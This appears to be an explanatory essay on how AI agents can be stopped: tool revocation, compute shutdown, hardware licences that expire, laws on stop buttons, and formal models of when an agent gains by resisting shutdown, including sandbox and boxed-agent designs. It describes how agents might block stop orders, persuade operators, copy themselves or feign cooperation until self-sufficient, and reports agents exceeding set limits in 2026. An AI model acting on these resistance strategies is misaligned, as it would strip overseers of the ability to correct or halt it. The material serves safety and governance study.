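An agent that books travel needs a payment account, and one that writes software needs access to a code repository. The organisation using the agent can revoke its digital keys to these services, or the services can refuse them. The agent's program may keep running, but it can no longer act through those services.

Losing one tool doesn't necessarily end the task. According to *The Law of Stop*, the program may retry, substitute another tool or send the task through a different channel. Zhu and Wang's tests showed that losing a tool also doesn't necessarily cancel work that a service has already accepted.

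Organisations can reduce both problems by giving agents fewer permissions from the start. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes a standard catalogue of software risks, lists "excessive agency" among the leading risks of applications built on language models. It recommends giving a system only the permissions its task requires and having a person approve consequential actions. These measures limit the damage an agent can do before anyone notices a problem, but they don't stop an agent that is already running.

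Impostors can exploit any channel for stopping an agent. In one case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez concludes that the systems that check who sent a stop order and carry it out should work independently of the agent.

### Removing computing power

Turning off the machines that run an agent doesn't depend on which tools the agent has. But the model and the program that acts on its output usually run on servers belonging to different firms, and stopping either one leaves the other running. If a cloud company shuts down the program's server, someone can restart the program elsewhere, and the model stays available to its other users. If the provider stops serving the model, the program may still have requests under way.

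Cutting power to a server stops everything running on it. It may also destroy the logs needed to find out what the agent did, and it can't recall messages the agent has already sent. If the agent controls physical equipment, a sudden halt can itself be dangerous. Chemical plant operators follow a fixed shutdown sequence because an abrupt stop can release the heat and pressure that the running process keeps in check. Similarly, people stopping an AI agent may have to save its logs before they turn off the server.

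Stopping an agent externally also requires knowing where it is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI and finds that some monitoring is already possible. Cloud companies' billing systems record which chips a customer uses and for how long, but each company sees only its own customers, and nobody's records cover privately owned machines. Software can distinguish AI training from other computing work with 95% accuracy when users cooperate, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. Methods designed to find large training runs could also miss a single running agent, which needs far less computing power.

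### Permission that expires unless someone renews it

With the controls described so far, the agent keeps running until somebody notices a problem, decides to act and reaches the right system. A permission that expires reverses this default, because the agent stops unless someone keeps renewing the permission.

Engineers have long used this idea. On a train with a dead man's switch, the driver has to keep holding down a pedal or handle, and the brakes come on if the driver collapses. A watchdog timer counts down and resets a device unless the device's program restarts the count at regular intervals, so the device resets if the program freezes. Engineers often design safety systems in chemical plants so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards a safe state.

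A standard watchdog timer isn't enough to stop an agent, because the program it monitors restarts the count. This catches a program that freezes, but an agent that values running would keep restarting the count indefinitely. Someone else has to restart it, as a train driver does with a dead man's switch, using a signal the agent can't forge.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building a dead man's switch into the chips that run AI systems. His reason is that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in an unknown location that have physical shielding and no internet connection. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block controls some simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and works as follows:

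1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it returns a licence for that number, signed with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

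The random number prevents anyone from using the same licence twice. Having many blocks makes tampering harder, because an attacker has to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

An earlier design would be quicker to introduce but easier to attack. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes putting the licence check in firmware, the built-in software that operates a chip. Each licence covers one chip for a set number of clock cycles, and the chip halts when it has used them up. Petrie warns that a sophisticated physical attack at a single point could defeat a firmware design.

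*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the general scheme as a signed licence, a meter that measures use, and a mechanism that slows or stops a chip without a valid licence. It says research on such licensing is at an early stage. According to Ansari, on-chip meters still have no working prototypes. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years and sufficiently wide deployment another 4 years, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Permissions that expire in software are available sooner, since many online services already issue access keys that expire after a set time, but they restrict an agent only while it needs those services.

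Letting a licence expire also stops an agent more slowly than a switch does. If a licence lasts a day, an agent can run for up to a day after the authoriser decides not to renew it. The firmware design would ideally let a chip store several licences to avoid interrupting legitimate work, but with seven daily licences stored, the delay could be a week. Petrie's design limits operations instead of hours, so an allowance that lasts one day at full speed lasts ten days at a tenth of that speed.

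Shorter licences would reduce the delay but make a broken connection more harmful. If licences last one day and the link to the authoriser fails for two days, every chip that depends on that link stops, including those doing useful work. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

Attackers may also target the control itself. A thief with the authoriser's key could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key. Attackers have already targeted safety controls in industry. In 2017, investigators found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the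 plant down.

Somebody also has to decide whether to renew the authorisation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving this power to a national regulator or a treaty body, which could use it as a "pause button" for AI development even after the chips were in use. Perez points out that the effect depends on who decides and on what evidence. If the authoriser's computer approves every request automatically, the agent will again run until somebody intervenes.

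### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be built so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The requirement doesn't apply yet, because an amending law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

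*The Law of Stop* criticises Article 14 for requiring a stop button without settling who may order its use or on what evidence. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and no public authority may press the button. Companies that use a high-risk system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but they may lack both the information to judge this and the means to halt parts that other firms control. A firm that puts its own name on a system or substantially modifies it takes over the provider's legal duties, so the duty to act can pass to a company less able to stop the system than the one that built it. The Act specifies whom each party must notify but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

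Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and Vietnam lets its authorities order a suspension after a serious incident. None of the instruments in force covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply.

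Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI, and he kept 1,213 of them. In 972 of these, or about 80%, nobody stopped the system. In 632 of those 972 incidents, a way to stop the system was possible but not in place, usually because no one had the legal authority to order a stop (506 cases) and otherwise because the technology was missing (126).

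The pattern was the opposite for autonomous systems, where the missing element was technical in 30 of the 35 such cases. This supports a legal duty to build in the means of stopping an agent, but only weakly for software agents, because 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and just six involved software agents. The database also mainly records things that went wrong, so stops that prevented harm are probably underrepresented. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting interruption.

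### Emergency powers

Perez proposes a law under which a public agency could order companies to interrupt an agent's activity when it threatens serious and imminent harm. The order could go to suppliers of computing power, firms that host models, and services that carry an agent's requests to its tools. It would have to name the activity, give reasons, limit disruption to other users and say what must happen before the agent can run again. It would lapse after a short period unless the agency showed it was still needed. Because no single company controls every place where an agent can be stopped, the companies involved would have to agree on a plan before deployment.

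The AI Kill Switch Act, which was introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 but hasn't passed, would require large developers to be able to stop their models from running and to cut off access to them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents. These orders would go to the company operating the AI, so they might be of little help if the AI were running on someone else's machines.

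Without legal powers, an emergency response depends on voluntary cooperation. After the Conficker computer worm began to spread in 2008, antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together to contain it. One participant said the group couldn't force anyone to do anything, because people would have left. An AI system outside its operator's control could present the same coordination problem, with less time to solve it if the system acted quickly.

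### Where external controls fall short

In 2026, agents being tested at several AI laboratories went beyond the limits their developers had set, and developers paused some of their work in response. These incidents show that containment was weak, not that the agents resisted shutdown.

**Copies on other hardware.** Containment matters because most external controls work only in places that people know about and can reach. Shutting down a server doesn't affect a copy on another company's server, and revoking an account doesn't affect a copy that uses a different one. Chip licences could stop copies in unknown places, but only on chips built with the mechanism. The meter in Petrie's design counts operations without identifying the model that performs them, so to stop one agent, the authoriser would have to work out which chips it was using and stop all other work on them too.

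Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of the versions of a model still under their control. Perez found no instrument addressed to the websites that distribute models.

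**Stopping a system can harm the people who rely on it.** In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't fully restore public access to Fable 5 until 1 July. The stop worked, but it affected far more people than the order required. The harm could be much greater if the system ran essential services. Perez imagines an agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power away from its desalination plants. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, and people may be without drinking water for days. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

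People sometimes don't stop a system even when they can. In 340 of the 972 incidents in which nobody stopped the system, a means of stopping it was available. Halting a system may lose money for the company running it, and people who supervise a reliable machine tend to trust it too much and stop paying attention. Pilots are supposed to break off a landing when their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of cases.

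People may fail to press even a simple stop button when a life is at stake. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

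## What enforcement does to the agent's incentives, and how the two remedies combine

An external control limits what an agent can do and also affects what the agent could gain by resisting. A robot vacuum cleaner that values running has no reason to disable its power switch if nobody ever turns it off. Once its owner starts using the switch, the robot would be better off without the switch. Whether the robot tries to disable it depends on how often she uses it, how likely the attempt is to work and what the robot would lose by trying.

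### A model of confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when a very capable AI system would do better by seizing control from people than by leaving them able to shut it down. His model has four quantities:

- r is the agent's reward for each step of running.
- γ is its discount factor.
- p is the chance at each step that people shut it down for good.
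- C is the one-off cost of confronting them, such as resources used up or damage suffered. (This is separate from c, the value an agent places on running.)

An agent that complies earns r now and goes on earning it until somebody shuts it down, so each step counts for γ(1 − p) times as much as the one before. An agent that confronts people loses C, earns nothing on that step, and then runs forever. Confrontation is the better choice if

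$$-C+\frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}\;>\;\frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown at each step, the agent would give up to 3.74 steps' worth of reward to remove the threat. With γ = 0.99 and only a 1% chance, it would give up to 48.75. An agent with γ = 0.5 wouldn't confront people even if the chance of shutdown were 50% and C were zero, because it would lose a step's reward now to protect future rewards that it discounts heavily.

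Saklakov also claims that a misaligned agent, one whose reward includes no penalty for harming or disempowering people, will almost always have an incentive to confront them. His formula doesn't support a claim that broad, since the agent with γ = 0.5 is misaligned in this sense and still complies. His result that an aligned agent never confronts people is true more or less by definition, because he represents alignment as a C larger than anything the agent could gain.

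He then models this as a game in which people can either trust the agent or shut it down first. He concludes that peace is stable only if the agent would lose by confronting people, because otherwise they would expect it to betray them and would shut it down first. But he keeps the agent's incentive the same whether or not people trust it. If trusting the agent means never shutting it down, p is 0, and confrontation would only lose the agent C and one step's reward. Peace would then be stable, but only because people had given up using the control.

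Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, objects that p and C change over time. C would be high at first, because an AI system that still relied on people for factories and precision parts would lose access to both by starting a conflict. Potapov suggests that such a system might do better to cooperate while it built its own industry away from Earth and gradually moved out of people's reach. This qualitative argument gives a reason to expect resistance later rather than never. The system's dependence on people works like an external control that weakens as the system becomes self-sufficient.

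### Resisting or complying

Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, but external controls are meant to make it fail, so the following calculation adds a chance of failure. The numbers in the rest of this section are illustrative unless a source is named. The vacuum cleaner has finished its rooms, gains 0.6 points from each further step and has a discount factor of 0.9. If it resists successfully, it runs forever, which is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If it fails, its owner switches it off for good and it gets nothing. If it complies, it runs until she stops it, which is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)), where p is the chance that she stops it at each step.

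| Chance of a stop at each step | Value of complying | Success rate above which resisting pays, if trying is free | Success rate above which resisting pays, if trying loses 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.50 | 92% | Resisting never pays |
| 10% | 3.16 | 53% | 69% |
| 50% | 1.09 | 18% | 35% |

Frequent stops with weak enforcement therefore give the agent a reason to resist. Suppose the robot can defeat the control one time in four. If its owner stops it at 10% of steps, it does better by complying, but if she stops it at half of them, it does better by resisting. Both thresholds rise if the attempt itself lowers the robot's payoff. Saklakov's assumption that the agent earns nothing on the step when it resists would also raise them, from 53% to 58% and from 18% to 20%.

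If the robot loses no points for trying, the thresholds don't depend on how much it values each step of running, because that value multiplies both sides of the comparison. The value of a step matters a great deal once trying loses the robot points. If each step were worth 6 points instead of 0.6, losing 1 point would raise the 53% threshold by less than two percentage points. The robot's patience matters in either case. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no points lost for trying, the thresholds fall from 53% to 9% and from 18% to 2%.

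The table also assumes that a failed attempt ends the run. If the owner blocks the attempt but lets the robot carry on as before, the robot loses nothing by failing, so an attempt with no other downside is worth making however unlikely it is to work. The same is true if she never notices the attempt. A control therefore deters resistance better if it detects attempts as well as withstanding them.

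The owner can also make complying more attractive by limiting every stop to a one-step pause, after which the robot resumes with its memory intact. With a 50% chance of a stop at each step, this raises the value of complying from 1.09 to 4.14 and the threshold for a free attempt from 18% to 69%. It works only if the robot expects her to restart it.

### How the built-in remedies change the calculation

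In this example, a payment of 6 points exactly makes up for a permanent stop. Complying is then worth 6 however often the owner stops the robot, so the robot gains nothing by resisting, even if it is certain to succeed. A payment of 3 still leaves the robot preferring to run, but it raises the thresholds for a free attempt from 53% to 76% and from 18% to 59%, as long as the robot forfeits the payment if it resists and fails. Enforcement can therefore make up for a payment that is somewhat too small. If the payment is too large, the robot tries to get itself stopped, and a stronger switch doesn't prevent this.

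A robot that ranks obeying stop orders above everything else can still gain by keeping those orders from reaching it. With a 10% chance of a stop at each step, blocking every order would be worth 6 − 3.16 = 2.84 points. This robot needs a control that protects the channel for orders, or one that stops it when the channel fails, such as a permission that expires.

**Neutrality about length.** For an agent trained to be neutral about how long it runs, almost any loss from trying to resist is enough to make it comply. Losing 0.1 points would raise the ordinary robot's threshold only from 53% to 54%, but it would be enough to make a neutral one comply. Thornley points out that people can create such a loss themselves. They can make resistance use up resources, or train the agent to be averse to resisting, which would help even if the aversion were weak and patchy. They can also pledge to stop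 supporting or trading with any agent they catch resisting.

However, people can't deter a neutral agent by threatening to shut it down. In the table, the ordinary robot complies because a failed attempt would end its run, but a neutral robot doesn't count that as a loss. To deter it, a penalty has to leave it worse off within a run of a given length. A small penalty may also fail if the agent takes its survival after resisting as evidence that it is powerful. In Thornley's example, the penalties for resisting would have to add up to more than 6 points across the two run lengths.

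For an agent whose goal is to be shut down, frequent stops have the opposite effect and reduce its incentive to force a shutdown. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 points to the vacuum cleaner and running is worth nothing. Waiting for its owner to switch it off is worth 4.74 points if there is a 10% chance that she does so at each step, and 8.18 if the chance is 50%. It could instead short-circuit its battery, which might start a fire. If a failed attempt meant that it would never be shut down, short-circuiting would be the better option when the chance of success was above 47% in the first case and 82% in the second.

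A safe shutdown button within easy reach would remove the robot's temptation to bring about a dangerous shutdown, but the robot would press it before doing any work. The designer has to put the button within reach of any agent that could bring about a dangerous shutdown, but out of reach of less capable agents.

### Conitzer's two sandboxes

Conitzer's design is meant to do this by placing a shutdown button between a weak inner sandbox and a strong outer one. He also suggests training the AI to change its surroundings as little as possible, so that if it left the inner sandbox, it would press the button and do nothing else.

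In principle, each part of the design can make up for a failure of the other. An AI that could escape both sandboxes would reach the button first. If it wanted to shut down, it would have no reason to attack the outer sandbox. The outer sandbox would still be there to contain an AI that preferred to keep running.

The AI's communication with people limits how secure the outer sandbox can be. The AI has to communicate with somebody to be useful, and Conitzer points out that it could use text messages to persuade a person to change its computing environment. He considers sealing the sandbox completely and looking at the AI's work only after it has shut down. But the work might be designed to trick people into restarting the AI outside the sandbox. The AI might have a reason to do this if it suspected that people were looking at the work before the shutdown.

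### An agent whose horizon ends at the door

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose a different combination, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with one human operator. It writes text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends first, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit.

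The agent remembers earlier episodes, but it plans only for the current one. In episode i, which has m steps, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{i,0}+r_{i,1}+\dots+r_{i,m-1}\,\big]$$

Rewards in later episodes don't appear in this sum. Suppose the agent could write a message that would persuade the operator to put it in charge of a bank. Nothing could happen at the bank until the operator had left the room, and by then all the rewards for the episode would be settled. Influence over the bank would add nothing to the agent's score, so it would have no reason to give up any reward to get it. In a later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) call an agent in this position "unambitious". They try to make power outside the room useless to the agent because, they argue, designers can never close every loophole in the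 way it receives its reward.

BoMAI has a fixed horizon, and the door enforces it. The agent loses nothing when an episode ends on time, but it can lose reward when one ends early. If the operator opens the door with 20 steps left, the agent could lose as much as 20 points, so it has a reason to keep the operator in the room until the time limit. It might do this by being interesting or by making threats. Cohen and colleagues consider whether the agent might threaten damage outside the room to get a high reward. They reply that it can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, so the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing.

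The agent also has to learn that influencing the outside world is useless. An advanced agent might wonder whether its reward is the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. Both theories fit everything the agent has seen if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. If the reward is the stored number, the agent could try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the number.

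Cohen and colleagues address this by changing how plausible the agent finds each theory before seeing any evidence. A theory that needs ℓ cells of memory to predict what happens during an episode starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, every ten additional cells divide the weight by 1,024. A theory in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track the outside world during the episode, so it should need more memory than one that tracks only the room.

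They prove that as β approaches 0, so does the chance that the agent never settles permanently on harmless theories. The proof assumes that the harmful theories need more memory than the harmless ones. As a first check, they looked at programs that scored above the median on a public set of learning tasks and found that these used more memory in larger environments. This fits the assumption but is far from a test of it on an agent that models the world.

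The guarantee also applies only in the long run. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that an agent should learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

For safety, BoMAI can't send an email or operate a machine, and a person has to carry every result out of the room. It also needs a human mentor to take over some episodes while it learns, although it relies on the mentor less and less and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The operator's judgement determines the reward, so the agent has an incentive to be convincing, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking it in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal. They acknowledge that nobody could run BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the whole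 world along with many alternatives.

A practical system would have to approximate it, probably through training. But the simulated robot that learned to hop for a million steps shows that an agent trained in short episodes may still plan beyond them.

### Whether two safeguards multiply

Saklakov argues that developers need several layers of safety because checking a complex agent's incentives in advance may take an impractical amount of computation. Suppose a built-in commitment fails in 10% of cases and an external control fails in 20%. If the failures are independent, there is a 2% chance that both fail. This is the chance of disaster only if each safeguard is enough by itself to prevent one.

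BoMAI doesn't meet the first condition, because its short horizon and its sealed room depend on each other. If the room leaks, even an agent that plans only for the current episode may be able to increase its reward by acting outside before the episode ends. If the agent's goal extends beyond the episode, it can use the operator to carry out its plans after the door opens, even if the room is perfectly sealed. If the horizon and the room fail independently, with probabilities of 10% and 20%, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%.

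Conitzer's design is closer to a pair of backups, but both may fail for the same reason. A more capable AI is more likely to break out of the outer sandbox. It may also be more likely to develop a concern for its own survival, a possibility Conitzer raises. The table shows how this could affect the result if one agent in ten is highly capable.

| | Less capable agents (90%) | Highly capable agents (10%) | All agents |
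|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment fails | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Control fails | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| Both fail | 0.75% | 35.75% | 4.25% |

The failures are independent within each group, and the overall rates are 10% and 20%. But the two safeguards fail together more than twice as often as the 2% obtained by multiplying those rates. Among the highly capable agents, which could do the most damage, they fail together more than a third of the time.

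The failures can also be linked because an agent attacks the control only if its commitment has failed. Suppose the control fails by accident with 11% of agents that leave it alone, and always fails when an agent attacks it. If one agent in ten attacks, the control fails in about 20% of cases, and both safeguards fail together in 10%. Tests on agents that keep their commitments would reveal only the accidental failures. To find out how well the control works as a backup, testers need agents that are trying to defeat it.

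A designer can reduce the chance that both safeguards fail for the same reason. If the owner can waive the robot's commitment to stop and also renews the licence that keeps it running, the robot can defeat both safeguards by persuading her. If someone who never communicates with the robot renews the licence instead, persuading the owner isn't enough, unless that person approves whatever she asks for.
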